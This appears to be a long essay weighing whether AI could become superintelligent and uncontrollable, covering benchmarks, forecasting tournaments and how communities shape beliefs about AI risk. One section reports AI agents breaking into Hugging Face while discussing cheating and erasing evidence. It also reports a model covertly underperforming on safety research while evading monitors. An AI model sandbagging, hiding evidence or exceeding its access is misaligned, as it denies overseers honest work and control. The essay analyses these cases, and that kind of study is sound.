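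Whether this process keeps growing or fades depends on how large each improvement is compared with the last. Suppose the first adds 10 units of ability, and each improvement makes possible another that is 0.8 times as large. The total gain would approach 50 units, which is 10/(1 − 0.8), and progress would fade. If each improvement were 1.1 times as large as the last, the gains would keep growing until something like a shortage of chips or electricity stopped them. Benchmark charts don't show the actual ratio, because they combine gains from AI's help with gains from more money, staff and computing power.

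In some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this because discoveries become harder to make over time and hardware improvement has slowed. He wrote that such "extraordinary claims" should require "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". METR's recent study of Anthropic is more direct evidence than either argument, and it led Davidson to expect automated research soon but left him less sure about an explosion.

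Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics on which AI development depends. This is a serious gap, although they collected the papers in September 2024, before most of the evidence described here existed. They also endorse the criticism that inferring general ability from benchmark results is an inductive fallacy. That criticism is too strong, because narrow evidence can make a broad conclusion somewhat more likely.

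### Can language models become superintelligent?

Newport thinks the labs have no idea how to build superintelligence. He thinks that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough and that many important technical innovations are missing. He says the labs avoid this problem by claiming that their models will find the innovations themselves. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he compares people who plan for superintelligence to a scientist who lectures on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone knows how to clone one.

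Newport has also offered a reason why the models can't fill the gap. According to dotterrer's summary of a podcast episode, he argued that a model trained to guess the next word of human writing is very unlikely to write better code than any human programmer. In particular, it couldn't write the code for its own successor, because no such code exists in the text it learned from.

Some of this is now out of date. Newport wrote in the 2025 Tyrannosaurus essay that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than simple demonstrations. Public models can now complete half of a set of software tasks that take skilled people 27 hours. As Mills reported in November 2026, an unreleased model helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no training text could have contained the proof. OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing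 problems in mathematics. People can no longer reasonably say that a language model can't contribute an important result that people have not already written down.

At least as summarized here, the podcast argument also leaves out reinforcement learning. A model that developers reward for correct answers can learn methods that no human text describes.

These results do not refute Newport's wider doubts. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and computers can check one written in a suitable form, but nobody can check as quickly whether a research programme deserves five years of funding. Computers have also played superhuman chess for decades without becoming superhuman at everything else. Still, sceptics should now say more precisely what they expect AI to fail at. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual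 work on a computer. He finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

Newport could also be right about language models and wrong to dismiss superintelligence. A commenter on his essay, who researches the safety of superintelligence and shares his doubts about language models, points out that human brains must work by some method, and says researchers might discover that method, or another one, within 20 years. Another commenter replied that such a method could be extremely hard to find, and that fusion power always seems to be 15 years away. Both guesses are reasonable.

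In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a sceptical argument that doesn't assume AI will stop improving. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Benchmarks mainly measure progress in methods. Passing the bar exam is weak evidence that a model can practise law, because a lawyer's daily work is very different from answering exam questions.

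Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has to affect the world. A very capable system may have little power if people restrict its access, monitor it and can shut it down. They therefore think control depends on many ordinary safeguards as well as on giving an AI the right aims.

Their account of adoption fits the Epoch and freelance results well. It fits AI companies less well, because these companies adopt their own tools very quickly and can automate research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. Their account of power also assumes that safeguards work, but some safeguards failed in the summer of 2026.

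### How much should rising scores change someone's mind?

The value of rising scores as evidence depends on how likely they would be if AI were not on the way to superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that current methods lead there. If they do, scores would very probably rise, say with probability 0.9. If they don't, scores might well rise anyway, because companies spend heavily on improving them, so call that probability 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a path to superintelligence:

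(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

Rising scores have moved this person from 10% to about 14%. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Starting probability of a path | Chance of rising scores if there is a path | Chance of rising scores if there is none | Probability after scores rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
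| 1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |

Progress by 2026 should have surprised people who were sure that language models were about to stop improving, and they should change their minds a lot. People who expected models to keep getting better at tests without becoming good independent researchers have less reason to change theirs.

The last two rows also help explain why communities can see the same benchmark scores rise for years and still disagree. Someone who starts at 1% ends at 1.5%, while someone who starts at 50% ends at 60%. If those starting probabilities came partly from friends, teachers or colleagues, rising scores won't remove the difference.

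More specific evidence can count for more. A doubling time as short as METR's might have a probability of 0.5 if there is a path and 0.2 if there isn't. Observing it would then raise 10% to about 22%. A halt in progress, which on the original assumptions has a probability of 0.1 with a path and 0.4 without one, would have cut 10% to less than 3%.

Repeating the calculation each time a new model beats the last one treats the gains as independent, but they may all have the same causes, such as more computing power and better reinforcement learning. Once the first gain has shown that these methods work, the next is likely whether or not they lead to superintelligence. If the gains were independent, each would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so five would raise the probability from 10% to 46%, and ten to more than 86%.

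Suppose each later gain has a probability of 0.95 if there is a path and 0.93 if there isn't. Five gains then raise the probability of a path from 10% to only about 15%. For the same reason, topping ten similar leaderboards on a model's release day does not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Success at something quite different would add more evidence, for example if an AI chose a research direction that experts had dismissed and it proved fruitful.

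### What models have already done

Engineers' fears also rest on how models behave. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face by exchanging tens of thousands of messages, including some about how to cheat on their tasks and erase evidence that they might have cheated. This behavior is much more directly relevant to human control than any mathematics score.

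Newport blames the incident on careless engineering. He says OpenAI ran the agents without proper safeguards because it badly wanted to do well on a hacking benchmark. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects the labs to cause more harm of this kind, but not extinction.

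One of his readers objected that companies have to test models in long, unsupervised runs because rivals, criminals and governments will use them that way. That is a reason to run such tests, but not a reason to run them behind weak barriers.

Newport also denies that these systems have intentions or plans. dotterrer replies that control doesn't depend on whether they do. A chess program steers the game towards a win whether or not it wants anything, and an AI agent could likewise steer events in a direction its makers tried to prevent. The reply is sound, so engineers can worry about losing control without believing that AI is conscious.

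Carelessness explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face better than it explains why they discussed hiding evidence. Still, an agent trained to get high scores might do so without any wider aim. Researchers could test Newport's explanation by restoring the safeguards, running similar tasks and seeing how much of the misconduct disappears.

Another case is harder to blame on a reckless test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when presented with it as research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

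The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI said that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The model was doing less than its developers asked, which is very different from trying to take power. But it did so covertly, and people who hope to use AI to make later AI safe need it to do that work honestly.

Both cases are good evidence that developers don't reliably control today's models, which makes a loss of control more likely if far more capable models arrive. They are much weaker evidence about whether such models will arrive. They also don't show how often models misbehave, because agents that follow instructions don't make the news.

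### When is it reasonable to act without proof?

The flaws that make benchmarks weak evidence of superintelligence also make them unreliable for ruling out dangerous abilities. For example, a model may fail a badly designed hacking test and still be good at hacking.

People often take precautions without proof. The safety researcher who replied to Newport's Tyrannosaurus essay gave the example of a space heater next to a curtain. Nobody can prove it will start a fire, but moving it is sensible. OpenAI takes a similar position in *AI progress and recommendations*. The company treats the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic and suggests that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI approaches recursive self-improvement.

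How much evidence a precaution needs depends on what it costs. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and a safety measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worth paying for whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, so people who put the probability at 10% and people who put it at 14% should both support it. If it costs $120 billion, the threshold rises to 12%, and only the second group should support it. We can't sensibly put a price on human extinction, but cheap measures will still need less evidence than expensive ones.

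Moving a heater takes almost no effort, whereas stopping AI development could delay medical treatments or leave less careful developers in the lead. Bareis and colleagues add that attention is limited, so politicians who concentrate on a speculative catastrophe may neglect harms that AI already causes. Another of Newport's commenters asked whether people should also stop sending radio signals into space, since hostile aliens might hear them. Someone who argued for precaution without considering the probability of harm or the drawbacks of acting would have no good reply.

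Some measures are useful whichever side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient, for example by strengthening its defences against cyberattacks. People who fear superintelligence and people who fear only careless companies could both support better barriers around test environments, outside investigations of serious incidents and limits on what unsupervised agents can access. A ban on training more capable models would need a stronger case, because if Newport is right about superintelligence, the ban would give up real benefits to prevent something that would never have happened.

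## Do people change their minds when they argue with outsiders?

If people's beliefs about AI risk depend on their friends and colleagues, time spent with well-informed outsiders should change those beliefs. Researchers have tested this several times since 2022, and people who already knew the subject well barely changed their minds.

### Four months of paid persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The rest were superforecasters, most of whom had finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).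 The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, which gave them good reason to argue well and to listen.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI.

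They suggest that people look harder for evidence against their own opinion when they might soon be proved wrong. A forecast about 2100 carries no such risk, so people can collect arguments for what they already think. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

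The tournament had asked people to guess one another's forecasts, and those who guessed well were much less worried. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of experts who guessed best put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the 20% who guessed worst put it at 32%. The paper suggests that the good guessers probably understood their opponents' arguments best. But people often assume that others think as they do, and most estimates in the tournament were low, so someone with a low estimate could guess well without understanding anybody's argument.

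In *The Extinction Tournament*, his review of the results on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubted that the debate had been a fair test. He suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI extinction, and thought a couple of months was too short to absorb it alongside a dozen other questions. One participant complained of meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

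By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that experts had given a 25% chance to the score AI reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while superforecasters had given it 7.2%. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about AI progress. It is little help in judging who is right about extinction, because forecasters' short-term accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about existential risk.

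### Eight weeks with the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project the institute ran in April and May 2023, partly to answer critics like Alexander. The project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them.

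The sceptics read essays arguing that AI risk is worth worrying about, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's opinion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, but the worried group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

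Argument doesn't explain all of that change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates of the risk and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began. Only one of the six mentioned learning something about the underlying question, after looking at how often other species had died out when humans arrived.

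The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through the tournament without becoming worried, so ordinary researchers might be easier to persuade. This stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of academics who had worked with their intellectual rivals, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

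Even a sceptic who spent ten hours a week on the project spent the rest of the week with the same people as usual. The project therefore tested whether people respond to outsiders' arguments, but not what would happen if they changed jobs, cities and friends.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because at the end of the project each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Some participants still felt misunderstood.

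Both groups also expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median worried participant gave an 88% chance. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. Many sceptics thought AI might remain a tool, a view much like one of the two outlooks Field found among AI researchers.

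Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the death of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The two groups gave fairly similar answers about the next thousand years.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Worried group (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
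| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Nobody has shown that people can forecast even a few decades ahead with much accuracy, so the figures for the year 3023 are best read as rough expressions of attitude. They still suggest that "sceptic" is a misleading label. One sceptic wrote that sceptics would consider a 1% risk high.

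Participants and the researchers then came up with about 250 ideas for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. The best idea was to look at whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Even this would do little to settle the disagreement between two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If evaluators hadn't found them by 2030, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would narrow. After weighting the two results by how likely the pair thought each was, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by about one percentage point, or 5%.

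Several surprising events together might shift people's estimates more than one would alone, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations. The break-outs of summer 2026 were at least partly the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics said they wanted, so asking the same 22 people for their estimates again would be informative.

### Closer on dates in 2026

Both projects are now dated, since they took place before reasoning models and before AI agents could do a day's work. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and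 the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The superforecasters gave the earlier date, although they had been the more cautious group about AI progress in 2022. The comparison is loose because the panel's experts are not the tournament's. But the panel also tracked 264 experts and superforecasters over nine months as they rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Because the panel is a survey and not a debate, its members were probably responding mainly to developments in AI over that period, as common exposure would predict.

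The 2023 project showed that people can agree about when AI will advance and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. On the 2026 panel, about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

The forecast dates may already be too late. The panel answered in April and May, and its median forecasts were that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks of up to about three and a half hours 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

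### Hearing the case for the first time

Forecasters who have debated AI for months have already heard most of the arguments. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked to people who were much newer to the subject. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented reasons to worry about advanced AI. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), the interviewees were contacted by unsolicited email and paid for their time. Most had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and a smaller number were people whose opinions about safety seemed especially useful.

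Most of the people chosen for their conference papers had not thought much about AI more than 50 years ahead, or had never heard of alignment. This supports Alexander's suspicion that experts can reject or ignore worries about AI risk without examining them. It also means their lack of worry in 2022 was weak evidence against the danger.

Gates's account gives impressions of how people change their minds, but no count of how many did. Gates thought established researchers have a settled picture of the world and need a real dialogue before a new idea fits into it. Gates also suspected that it helps if the interviewer is friendly, has some status and seems to belong to the interviewee's group. If so, the messenger affects how researchers receive an argument, as influence would predict. But a paid interviewee may also be more polite to a friendly interviewer without being more convinced.

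*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The survey matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the people whose views changed were not already very familiar with the arguments.

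| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining attendee was the only one who had heard nothing about the subject before. Two of the experts (20%) lowered their estimates.

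The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who thought the book's title absurd had little reason to attend. The audience's starting estimates were also ten times the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, though the audience was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

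The design also allows other explanations. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and no comparison group heard a sceptic instead. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree, even though the survey was anonymous. People answered immediately after the event, so the change may have faded within a week. They also rated their earlier familiarity only afterwards, and those impressed by the talk might have decided that they had known very little.

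Newcomers plausibly change their minds more than veterans do, even if newcomers aren't gullible and veterans aren't closed-minded. A newcomer hears several arguments for the first time, while an expert who has already considered them learns nothing new and so has no reason to change their mind.

### Why the disagreement lasts

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they share the same starting assumptions, know each other's estimates and trust each other's rationality. Real forecasters can fall short of these conditions.

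Group loyalty is one possible explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would respond if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. This was one of the most informative questions in the project for the worried group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference to them. The sceptics would learn most from hearing that superforecasters had become more worried, which mattered less to the worried group.

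This is the project's best evidence that people's communities affect what they believe, but loyalty need not be the reason. The researchers think it's more likely that participants used their peers as a source of information. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen something important. Loyalty and trust would produce the same answers here, but an experiment could distinguish them by letting some people answer privately and telling others that their own group would see their answers. The two sets of answers should differ if loyalty is the reason, but not if trust is.

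The two sides also started from different assumptions. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Worried participants started from what happened to large animals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Teshi, a worried participant, noticed that these starting points also affect probability estimates. If extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 6%. If survival requires four things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 94%. Both calculations are correct, so the estimate depends on which outcome a person assumes will happen by default.

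Participants seem to disagree about what the evidence means as well as in their starting assumptions. If only their starting assumptions differed, the same discovery would multiply everyone's odds of catastrophe by the same factor, but their answers about METR's evaluations don't fit this. Judging by the sceptics' median answers, the odds would be about ten times higher if evaluators found the dangerous abilities than if they didn't. Yael's odds would be 1.8 times higher and Blake's only 1.1 times. Some worried participants even said the discovery would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators were catching such abilities early. Sceptics generally gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, while the worried group thought theory was often the best guide to something unprecedented.

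Even this comparison is uncertain, because participants may have pictured different discoveries. Someone who expects dangerous AI might imagine a model resisting a government's attempts to switch it off, while a sceptic might imagine one that barely meets the definition. People also often misjudge what would change their minds. Worried participants often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because of the growing political response to AI.

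## Does a social explanation of a belief count against it?

When months of argument change few minds, each side may start explaining the other's beliefs instead of answering its arguments. One side says worried engineers fear AI because they live among Rationalists, while the other says sceptics are calm because their departments never took the subject seriously. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this debunking, which means rejecting what people tell us by attributing a bias to them. He asks how often this can justify keeping our own opinion when others disagree. It does little to justify our opinion if the same charge applies to us.

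The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are not evidence about molecules, but he was right about benzene. An engineer who got the idea of runaway AI from a film could also be right.

"You just believe that because..." can point to a cause that is also a good reason for the belief, or to one that isn't. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. "You fear AI because you read Yudkowsky" might mean that Yudkowsky gave you an argument, which other people can check. It might also mean that you wanted to fit in with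 his readers, which would give nobody a reason to agree with you.

### When an origin is a reason for doubt

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, which are true purely because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, which also depend on how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, rejected the distinction. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely and decided they were bad. But in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of his Gifford Lectures, he observes that his contemporaries who studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine. He would probably have agreed too if he had gone there, and the appeal of Europe has nothing to do with whether the distinction is sound.

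Cohen had reasons for his belief, but so did the people at Harvard. He argued that you lack good reason to hold a belief over its rival unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than the other side's. Oxford may have offered an especially deep case for the distinction, but Harvard presumably offered an equally deep case against it. Cohen made an exception for beliefs with plainly better grounds. Someone who grew up believing that the Earth is round can admit that they would believe it was flat if they had been raised to, and still point to overwhelming evidence that it is round.

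AI researchers are often in Cohen's position. A safety fellow learns the detailed case for worry, while a student in a sceptical department learns the detailed case against it. An engineer who wants to claim the round-earth exception needs evidence that the other side lacks, such as results from unreleased models, rather than more reading from the same forum.

Cohen was not certain that his argument worked, and Boot, in an essay with the same title, calls it fallacious. White thinks these cases trouble us only because of something else, such as the discovery that intelligent people disagree. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) replies that a belief can be suspect even when nobody disagrees, as when a dictator has brainwashed everyone. She holds that a belief's origin matters when it gives us independent reason to think we have made a mistake.

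Vavova imagines an experiment in which everybody sees the same data on pet therapy for elderly patients. Half the participants have first watched a video with hidden cues that push them towards one interpretation. The experimenters later reveal this, but not who saw which video. A participant who found the data compelling now has a 50% chance of having misread it, so she should become less confident. Looking at the data again won't help, because it would seem compelling to her either way. An experimenter could also have been influenced by hidden cues, but she has no evidence that she was, so she needn't worry. The mere possibility of influence is not enough reason to lower our confidence, or we would have to give up nearly everything we believe.

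By this standard, neither a worried engineer nor a sceptic can answer a charge of groupthink by insisting that they are right about AI risk.

### Would the engineer be worried anyway?

One test of whether a belief's origin counts against it is whether the person would hold the belief even if it were false. If so, their holding it is very weak evidence that it is true. The test has to be adjusted for forecasts, since nothing that happens in 2035 can affect what an engineer thinks in 2026. The adjusted test is whether the evidence so far would have looked different if AI were not heading for catastrophe, and whether the engineer would have responded to the difference.

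Two hypothetical engineers, Ruth and Daniel, work at the same lab. Ruth read Yudkowsky at 17 and joined because she already thought AI might kill everyone. Daniel joined for the salary and found the idea silly, but became worried after a year of seeing safety results. Both now tell a journalist that they are afraid.

In this invented example, an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's unpublished safety results are alarming. How much each engineer's worry should change that estimate depends on how likely the engineer was to be worried if the results were alarming, and how likely if they were not.

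| Engineer | Chance of worry if the results are alarming | Chance of worry if they are reassuring | Outsider's new probability that they are alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Daniel, if he was responding mainly to the results | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Daniel, if he was responding mainly to his colleagues | 60% | 50% | 23% |

Ruth's worry is almost no evidence of risk, because she would very probably have been worried whatever the lab had found. She may still have excellent arguments, which an outsider can judge without knowing anything about her. She can also report particular facts, such as a model hiding its reasoning in a certain test, and her earlier beliefs don't make those reports worthless. It would be much more informative if she stopped worrying.

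Daniel's testimony is stronger evidence, but only if the results changed his mind. He also had lunch with people like Ruth throughout that year, and they may have persuaded him instead. An outsider should ask him which results worried him, what he would have expected to see if the danger were small, and whether colleagues who saw the same results stayed calm. Journalists are less likely to hear from colleagues who stayed calm.

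Even at its best, Daniel's worry is evidence about the safety results and only indirectly about extinction. Suppose the outsider gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks alarming results are 65% likely if AI is heading for catastrophe and 15% likely if it isn't. These figures imply the 20% starting probability of alarming results in the table. Daniel's worry then raises the probability of catastrophe from 10% to about 21%, much less than it raises the probability of alarming results, which goes from 20% to 60%.

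Real people are harder to classify. Bengio resembles Daniel, since he says an unexpected acceleration in AI changed his mind. Altman partly resembles Ruth, because he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI had any results.

### The same questions for the sceptics

In 1976 David Bloor, who taught at Edinburgh University's Science Studies Unit, proposed a rule against explaining our opponents' beliefs by their social ties and our own by the evidence. *SOCI 325*, a set of lecture slides on the sociology of science, quotes his principle of symmetry: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." Under this rule, a historian who explains a failed theory by its supporters' training, loyalties and rewards should look for the same influences behind a successful one. Bloor also wanted sociologists to apply the rule to their own work.

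Critics have often taken this to mean that all beliefs are equally good. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor says he was asking for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and that his rule already assumes some beliefs are true and others false. He also rejects the idea that society determines what scientists think and evidence has no effect. But the rule has a weakness, because checking a result and copying a friend's opinion are both things people learn from a community, and calling them the same type of cause would hide the difference that matters most to an outsider.

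McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses research on "cultural cognition", which suggests that people's cultural background drives their attitudes to politically contentious science, such as global warming. This is another reason to look at both sides, because there is no obvious reason why AI sceptics would be unaffected.

Academic departments teach students which problems are serious. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while all of them knew at least a little about logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Someone can have a long and successful career in machine learning without having to answer the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI. But academics also have good reason to be wary of those arguments. Researchers in their field have a history of promising human-level machines that didn't arrive, and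 peer review, though flawed, forces researchers to answer people who don't already agree with them.

Field also found that people's technical opinions correlated with what they wanted. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 in agreement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8. Whether an off switch works doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so wishful thinking may be affecting the first group and dread the second. But the answers could also be reasonable, because people who trust the off switch have less reason to want AGI delayed.

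Researchers who study AI's ethics and present-day harms compete with AI safety researchers for money and political attention. The UCL team and Bareis and colleagues have both objected to how much political attention speculative dangers get. Someone who has spent ten years on biased algorithms or surveillance has a professional reason to see extinction as a distraction. They also know of harms with identifiable victims, and they are right that politicians have limited time. None of this shows how likely extinction is, because a danger can get too much attention and still be real.

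Company leaders' incentives are easier to see. Huang would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Yann LeCun, who according to Field considers the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero, spent years leading AI research at Meta, a company with a large stake in the technology. But LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and all three built their reputations on neural networks. Hinton worked for Google for a decade and still became alarmed. Neither their training nor a big employer's money can fully explain why the three disagree. Leaders also hear from customers, and may know better than a safety researcher how slowly most organisations adopt new technology.

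Technology critics such as Newport and Ball write for readers who like to see Silicon Valley's claims challenged. Ng described a cycle of praise and escalation among people who warn about AI, and a critic with a newsletter could just as easily fall into it. But critics who don't work for an AI company are free to call an incident careless when the company's staff might prefer to call it a sign of dangerous intelligence. The best check on critics is whether they revise specific predictions that fail. Newport's low opinion of coding models in 2025, for example, needs revising.

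### Debunking the worried, and debunking the calm

Someone who wants to debunk the engineers' worry can point out that Rationalists expected uncontrollable AI long before any system could do much, and that they passed this expectation on to people who later founded, funded and staffed the labs. According to Newport's op-ed, which Zappable quotes, the only question Rationalists leave open is how far their own trained minds can stop AI's transformation of the world from ending in extinction. A belief like that can survive almost any result, because believers can treat a model that fails a safety test as dangerous and suspect one that passes of hiding something. The labs would therefore contain plenty of frightened people even if future AI were going to be easy to control.

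The worried engineers can reply that events have tested part of what they believe. They expected AI to improve quickly, and they could have been wrong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts were more worried than superforecasters and also less surprised by AI's progress. Hinton and Bengio reached similar fears from outside the movement. Doctors believe in germs largely because they learned about them in medical school, so learning a belief from a community doesn't by itself count against it.

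This reply works well for beliefs about rapid progress and less well for beliefs about loss of control. The summer's break-outs and the model that covertly underperformed on safety research are relevant evidence, and both cases could have turned out reassuringly. But they concern present models, and nobody has yet observed what a vastly more capable model would do. An outsider should therefore discount a lab employee's p(doom) more heavily than the same person's forecast of what AI will be able to do next year.

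The sceptics' lack of worry fails the same test as Ruth's worry. Most of the conference authors Gates interviewed in 2022 were new to the subject. They were calm before they had heard the case for worry, so they would have been equally calm if that case had been correct. Their colleagues considered the subject fringe, which gave them little reason to look into it.

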